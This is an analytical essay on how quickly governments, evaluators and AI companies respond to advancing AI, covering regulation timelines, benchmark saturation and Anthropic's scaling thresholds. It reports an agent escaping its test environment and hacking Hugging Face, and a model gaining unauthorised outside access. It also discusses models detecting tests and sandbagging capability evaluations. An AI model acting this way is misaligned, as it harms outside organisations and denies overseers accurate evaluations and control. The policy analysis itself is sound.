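Several slow steps lie between development and widespread use. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with a legal research tool. One company builds a better language model, another uses it to build the tool, and somebody has to persuade law firms to adopt it. The firms may also have to retrain staff and change how they check work. Each step gives institutions a chance to intervene, so a regulator could set rules for lawyers' use of AI without following how the model was made.

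Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising are plain. They also note that hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. This second example shows that adoption can be slow, but also that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to it by changing a default.

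Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They think it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. A model can't redesign a hospital's procedures by improving its own code. For the same reason, they say, no one should treat a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

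This makes the argument hard to test with benchmarks, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence could count against it. They plan to turn their project for evaluating agents into an early warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say their claims about barriers to adoption will then face a much harder test.

Evidence from businesses supports them so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues,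 2026) found little evidence that AI would soon reduce total employment, although routine clerical jobs were declining.

A long delay would not be unusual. The United Nations panel notes that factories had electricity for decades before it clearly made them more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

However, agents were far weaker for most of those three years than they are now, so the executives' answers are better evidence of how slowly firms absorb a technology than of what the latest models will do once firms absorb them.

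The surveys also leave out AI use outside work, which has spread very quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. A manager may have to reorganise a department to raise productivity with AI, but anyone with an app can make a fake sexual image of a classmate. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries.

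Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some harms have come quickly and unexpectedly, including the effects of chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. They conclude that institutions should get better at reacting to harms nobody predicted, which is difficult for slow institutions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Computer security is a hard test for the slow-adoption argument because the software that attackers target is already in wide use. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at an unprecedented rate. OODA Loop's *Mythos AI may be a cybersecurity threat* describes this ability as unintended. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD,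 was 27 years old.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software.

Finding a software flaw is much quicker than fixing it. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix (called a patch), check that the patch doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. AI can write patches quickly, but Expel's *Anthropic Mythos what to know part two* notes that many companies' compliance rules still require a person in the process. Suppose AI finds 100 serious flaws a week in a group of programs, and the maintainers can fix only 20 a week. After ten weeks, 800 flaws are still unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model could find them.

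Patches can also help attackers, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model has given attackers an advantage, at least for a time. Slow adoption makes this worse, because a hospital that takes months to approve new software may be just as slow to install a patch, while a criminal group doesn't need anyone's approval.

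It is less clear how much of this was new. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport thought that some early independent tests made the model look more like Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. Epoch AI's review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The thousands of flaws found may therefore be partly due to how hard Anthropic looked.

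The size of the jump matters a great deal for judging Anthropic's claims, but much less for judging whether institutions have enough time. Without the jump, a model on the earlier trend would have become equally good at exploiting flaws around November 2026, and a law that takes years would still have come too late.

The case does support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by using the period between development and general release, the kind of opportunity Narayanan and Kapoor say institutions should use. But the head start was short. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, the company released a model of the same class to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026), with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start also depended on Anthropic's decision to restrict its own product, and another company might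 have chosen differently.

### What slow lawmaking protects

Governments can act quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

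Much of what makes lawmaking slow also protects people. Public hearings let people object to a rule that would burden them. A recorded vote lets citizens see whom to blame, and judicial review lets them challenge officials who exceed their powers. A company under an informal order has fewer of these protections, and so do customers who suddenly lose access to a product they rely on.

Stable law is also easier to plan around. In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, Andrew Askland points out that people settle most disputes without a court because they can predict roughly what a court would decide. They couldn't do this if the rules changed with every new model.

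Hasty rules can also be too blunt. The United Nations panel gives the example of banning all generative AI for children, which would cut them off from useful educational and medical tools while doing nothing to protect adults.

These are good reasons for careful deliberation, but they don't justify every delay. Hearings may improve a bill, but a year of waiting for a vote probably won't. Legislators can also start learning about a technology long before they regulate it. Askland argues that this makes it easier to write suitable rules later and may let the public influence the technology's design before that design is fixed.

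### Which risks leave time to respond

How much time slow adoption buys depends on who has to adopt AI before it can do serious harm.

| Risk | Who has to adopt AI first | Time gained from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Large job losses | Many firms, which must reorganise their work | Probably years |
| Errors in hospitals, schools or courts | The organisations themselves | Often enough to set rules first |
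| Scams and deepfakes | Individuals | Very little |
| Attacks on software | One capable group | Very little |
| Loss of control of a model inside an AI company | The company that built it | Almost none |

Even if most people have years to adjust to AI, some may not. The United Nations panel cites evidence that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect, which suggests that a country's institutions can influence the outcome.

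It is less clear how much the lag matters for biological weapons. A malicious group could adopt AI as quickly as any other, but it would also need materials and equipment. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how much of an obstacle these are. If the obstacle is serious, governments could gain time by controlling materials and equipment more strictly, however fast AI improves.

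Slow adoption of AI in other industries gives almost no protection against the feedback loop in AI research, because the loop requires only a few companies to use AI. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can keep AI under control without any scientific breakthrough. If they are wrong, slow adoption by law firms and factories won't help much, because AI companies adopt their own models quickly. Claude took over most of the code-writing at Anthropic in about 15 months, less time than most major laws take to pass and come into force.

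## How quickly have governments responded?

Governments have responded to AI at very different speeds. China put its first rules for chatbots into force four months after publishing a draft. The European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, until more than five years after it proposed its AI Act.

Government response times are hard to compare because a law can be dated from when it is proposed, adopted or brought into force. Companies may not have to follow every part at once, and regulators may get the power to punish them later still. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models entered into force in August 2024. Developers had to follow them from August 2025, but the EU could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

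| Measure | Proposed | Adopted or signed | In force | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | – | October 2023 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
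| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026, as a separate bill | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits January 2028) |
| White House Accord | – | September 2026 | First deadlines December 2026 | Voluntary |

### The EU's AI Act

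The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), dates from June 2024. It takes effect in stages, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs from August 2024 to August 2028.

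The last stages, which cover high-risk systems, have been postponed. Developers of stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the rules, instead of 2 August 2026. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as software that helps run a medical device, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Union took more than three years to agree on the AI Act but less than eight months to agree on delaying part of it. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was ready for signature on 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Moving a date is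 much easier than writing a law, but the same amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the signature.

The EU did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

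Those requests followed two serious incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests.

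However, the AI Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption applies to such incidents. If they are right, the EU cannot regulate the test in which the model escaped, even though it can regulate the model once a company sells it. This would be a large gap, because the feedback loop in AI research depends mainly on models that companies use internally.

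### State laws in the US

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed at the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 took effect three months after that, on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

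New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further by requiring the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to pay for an independent compliance audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

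Illinois took about five months to pass its AI law, counting from 3 February 2026, when a separate bill called the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), listed by FastDemocracy, appeared. This is a fairer estimate than the nearly 18 months between the passed bill's introduction and its passage. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that the bill was about predatory loans when senators introduced it in January 2025. They later replaced the whole text with rules for AI, which saved them from starting again with a new bill.

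The audits start in January 2028, 18 months after the governor's signature. That wait accounts for more than three-quarters of the 23 months between February 2026 and the start of the audits, so a faster legislature would have made very little difference.

The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will want to operate in all three states. If so, companies across the country will follow rules that Congress has not voted on.

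### Federal policy and the White House Accord

The federal government acted before the states did and then reversed itself. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

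Government testing of models continued after the change. The US and the UK both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the center evaluate new models before their release. This voluntary agreement is much weaker than a legal duty to submit to testing.

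The hacking incidents of summer 2026 produced a faster response. On 29 September, about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outsider to check it independently, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this.

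The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no new legal duties, although it mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response. Of those at the signing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now taking responsibility for safety.

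At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House task force in charge of it formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the following:

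| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These deadlines are short. The companies are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires any audits. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The board meeting is only an aim, and a company that misses any of these dates faces no penalty.

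The National Security Agency responded even faster. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agency didn't need a new law to act, but it could apparently only make a request, and the companies decided how much to do.

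### China and international agreements

China regulated generative AI services open to the public faster than any Western government. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), took effect that August. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content came out in March 2025 and took effect that September.

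China moved this quickly partly because its regulators can issue binding rules without a vote in an elected parliament. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which leaves roughly the same gap as in the EU's Act. They would not cover a laboratory that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

International agreements have also come quickly, but so far they contain very little that a country or company could be caught breaking. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said the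 two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this second agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised in writing to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not.

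Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be extremely fast for a global agreement, and the US had already announced "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national control over AI in a February White House statement, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

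### What the delays mean in terms of capability

One way to judge a delay is to ask how much AI might improve before it ends. If time horizons double every D months, a wait of m months multiplies them by:

growth = 2^(m/D)

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, D, is 3.6 months. At that rate, the EU's 16-month postponement spans 16/3.6, or 4.44, doublings, which is about a 22-fold increase (2^4.44). The table also uses the older doubling time of seven months to show how much the result depends on the trend.

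| Delay | Months | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, from signature to hiring an auditor | 3.1 | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Illinois, from signature to taking effect | 5.9 | 3.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| New York, from signature to taking effect | about 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| EU, postponement of stand-alone high-risk rules | 16 | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |
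| Illinois, from signature to the first possible audits | 17.9 | 31-fold | 5.9-fold |

Some of these delays are partly over, so it may be more useful to count from what models can do now. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If they doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach about 350 hours by January 2028, a little over 13 months later. That is two months of full-time work for one person. The audits that Illinois lawmakers voted for may therefore check models very different from any the lawmakers had seen when they voted.

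The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes a recent trend will continue for more than a year. A shortage of chips could slow the trend, and a stronger feedback loop could speed it up. The EU's high-risk rules also cover areas such as hiring and education, where AI may be improving at a different pace than in software.

The length of a task also doesn't measure how dangerous it is, so a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the risk. Rebuilding a large program might take a person a month and harm nobody, whereas writing a convincing scam email takes ten minutes.

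A delay also doesn't necessarily make a law out of date. Illinois requires an audit of whatever models a company has in 2028, so the requirement will fit much more capable models about as well as it fits today's, but nobody has to audit the models built before then. The same delay would do much more harm to a law tied to particular tests or computing thresholds.

### How much of the delay was a choice

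Some of the delay came from institutions that could not do the work in time. According to the amendment to the AI Act, the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies set up to oversee companies. A company can't easily show that its hiring software is accurate enough if nobody has said how to measure accuracy. Lawmakers could instead have kept the date and accepted any reasonable method until the standards were ready, which would have brought the rules in sooner but left companies unsure whether they were complying.

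The 18-month wait in Illinois was much more clearly a choice. Skadden points out that it gives developers time to set up compliance programmes and align them with California's and New York's requirements. That is a reasonable aim, but practical needs alone don't easily explain such a long wait, since six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors within about three months. Completing a full audit takes longer than hiring an auditor, but probably not 15 months longer.

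Other decisions resulted from disagreement over whether to regulate, which quicker procedures would not remove. Biden's order was already in force when Trump revoked it, and SB 1047 had already passed when Newsom vetoed it. The White House chose to make its accord voluntary. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar because many of them served interests that profit from having no rules. Trump's explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), was that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

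The pacing problem therefore explains less of this record than one might expect. When governments agreed on what they wanted, they usually acted within months. China had rules in four months, the EU added a new ban in about a year at most, and the US government used existing export controls to temporarily restrict access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The slowest measure, the AI Act, was also by far the broadest and applies to 27 countries.

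Fast measures have tended to be weak or narrow, however. The accord took effect quickly in part because the companies took on no legal risk by signing it. If it had come with large fines, they would probably have wanted to negotiate every definition, which might have taken a year.

### Staff, access and penalties

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal enforcement powers of any regulator covered here. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers build on one another. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself, appoint independent experts to help and ask for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers that break the rules up to 3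 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office gained new enforcement powers in August 2026, before it had the extra staff the Commission wants to handle them. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the office has 145 people in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the enforcement work, but their funding depends on the EU's 2027 budget, so they will arrive months after the powers began even if the money is approved.

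METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people, which gives a rough idea of how many companies such a team could study at once. Studying ten would take about 25 people, roughly a third of the two teams combined. That is possible, but those teams also have to assess documents, answer complaints and prepare legal cases, and they would need staff who could understand the latest models. Christoph warns that few independent experts are qualified to test such models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems sensible given these numbers.

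The AI Office is also likely to take a long time to fine anyone. Christoph compares it with the team that enforces the EU's law on large online platforms. That team opened cases against X and other companies within months, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. The investigations may still have changed how the platforms behaved, since companies take a rule more seriously when a regulator is asking about it. National regulators are further behind. A year after the deadline for member states to appoint their authorities, the Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on states properly appointing them and giving them enough resources.

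American states set much smaller penalties than the EU. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Its maximum fine in the EU would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The state laws probably work more through publicity than through fines, because a company about to sell shares would not want an auditor to report that it had ignored its own safety rules.

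The Illinois law reaches further than the EU's in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk is not limited to models on sale. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Developing" and "using" can include work inside the company, which matters if AI systems are doing more and more of the research at companies like Anthropic. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop an American company from using it to build its next model.

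The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine some models before their release, which most regulators can't, but its agreements with companies don't give it the power to stop a release. The European Union has most of the legal power to act on a danger, while most of the early access that could reveal one is in the United States.

### The new US Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can investigate quickly because congressional committees don't need the president's agreement to hold hearings or demand documents. The law firm WilmerHale expects committees to do both (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Committees could subpoena evidence that companies have so far kept private, such as how they divide their chips between experiments and other uses.

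Passing a law is harder, because a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress could turn the accord's four layers into legal duties, give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money and a right of access to models, or replace the state laws with a single national one. A national law could be stricter or weaker than the state laws, so its effect would depend on its terms, including whether it let states keep their own rules.

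If Congress began work on a law in January 2027, took a year to pass it and gave companies six months to comply, the law would take effect in mid-2028. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months and end up 32 times longer. Congress could shorten the wait by making some duties start on the day the law is signed. Incident reporting could be one of them, since state law already requires the largest developers to have procedures for it.

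## Can testing and company safeguards keep pace?

Most rules for advanced AI work only if somebody can test a model and act on the result. Evaluators work much faster than legislatures, so they have a better chance of keeping up. But tests go out of date too, and AI companies largely decide what outsiders can see.

### How tests run out

A benchmark can't show which models are better once they all score near the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, GPT-3 scored 43.9 and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 without cheating. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. The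 remaining differences between the best models could be due to chance, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Scores on harder tests also rise quickly. When researchers released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4 per cent. By April 2026, the best score was 44.7 per cent.

METR's time horizon saturates differently. If a model can do many of the longest tasks, METR knows that the model's horizon is long but has too few failures to work out an upper limit. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 5 hours to 66 would take more than a year. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

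Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after releasing Opus 4.6, reached the limit of METR's test. According to The Decoder, METR described the model's horizon as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR doesn't give precise estimates above that length.

Longer tasks are expensive to build because people have to be timed doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, and doubling the length of the tasks would double the cost. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. During that month, the best models' horizons would grow by about a fifth.

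Grading gets harder as well. A computer can check whether a short program gives the right output, but people may disagree about whether a month-long project went well. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones they care about. For now, METR's newer tasks let researchers measure higher levels of ability, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

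Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests. If a model fails a good test of a dangerous ability, its developer has evidence that the model lacks that ability, but once the model passes, the developer needs another reason to think it is safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI R&D as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

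### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behavior is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, for example because the files look artificial or the situation is too convenient. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks, but in only 0.5 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1.4 per cent. If the next model behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. The developer would seem to have halved the problem without improving the model's real behaviour. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias.

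Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test for dangerous skills could deliberately do badly. Its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Saturation is visible in the scores, but a model that hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it.

It isn't clear how large this effect is in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work, examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring what it does outside tests. Outsiders need much more access to use these methods than to ask a model questions.

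### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI companies use safety frameworks to make decisions based on measurements. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the automation of that research must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

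Anthropic assesses its models in periodic risk reports, which METR has reviewed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Besides the problems with its staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it.

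METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. That lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company could automate much of its own research without announcing it.

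Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research to one based on the pace of progress. Such a threshold can detect acceleration before AI has taken over all the research, which addresses one of METR's main objections. But the August report showed that the pace of progress is very hard to measure.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

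Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal this close to a threshold. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat but would not rule out a doubling.

The company's statements changed over the next three months. In late September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic had a strong reason to mention the possibility.

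METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same week, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Cotra went further and concluded from METR's separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic that the company had crossed it.

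The evidence makes a crossing of the threshold by October quite likely but does not prove it. METR's main estimate of the overall speedup is 1.9, slightly below the required doubling, with a wide margin of error. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace only 1.7-fold. However, as Cotra describes the conditions, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, but not of the whole doubling. Anthropic can also meet the first condition by *expecting* a doubling, so a company that thinks it may "imminently" cross the threshold has nearly crossed it already.

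METR's finding came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, long enough for time horizons to double at the recent pace. The review was unusually fast and well informed by government standards, but Anthropic had probably moved on to stronger models before the public learned that July's models might have triggered a warning.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that crossing the threshold calls for additional safeguards and that Anthropic did not think its models had reached it. Crossing it does not by itself oblige the company to stop training, because in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. An early warning is still useful if the company prepares the safeguards before it is certain that it needs them, rather than waiting for proof that the speedup is 2.0 and not 1.97.

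### Commitments that companies can change

Under a unilateral commitment to pause, a company has to stop if its safeguards aren't ready, whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic stopped for a year and its competitors didn't, the most capable models would soon belong to companies that had made no such promise. But if every company waits for the others to pause first, none of them will, and a company that knows it won't have to pause has less reason to get its safeguards ready on time.

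Anthropic's decision to drop the commitments has become a major point of criticism. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it when organising a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably didn't all object to the same thing.

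Companies also revise the details of their frameworks. Anthropic has changed its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, its rules for redacting risk reports, and how it reviews those reports. Some changes are improvements, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date. But a company that sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them could also move a threshold that becomes inconvenient. Outsiders can judge a change only if they know what the old rule would have required of the company's current models.

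A company can also do more than its framework requires. Anthropic delayed its next big training run in late November, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

### Evaluators inside the companies

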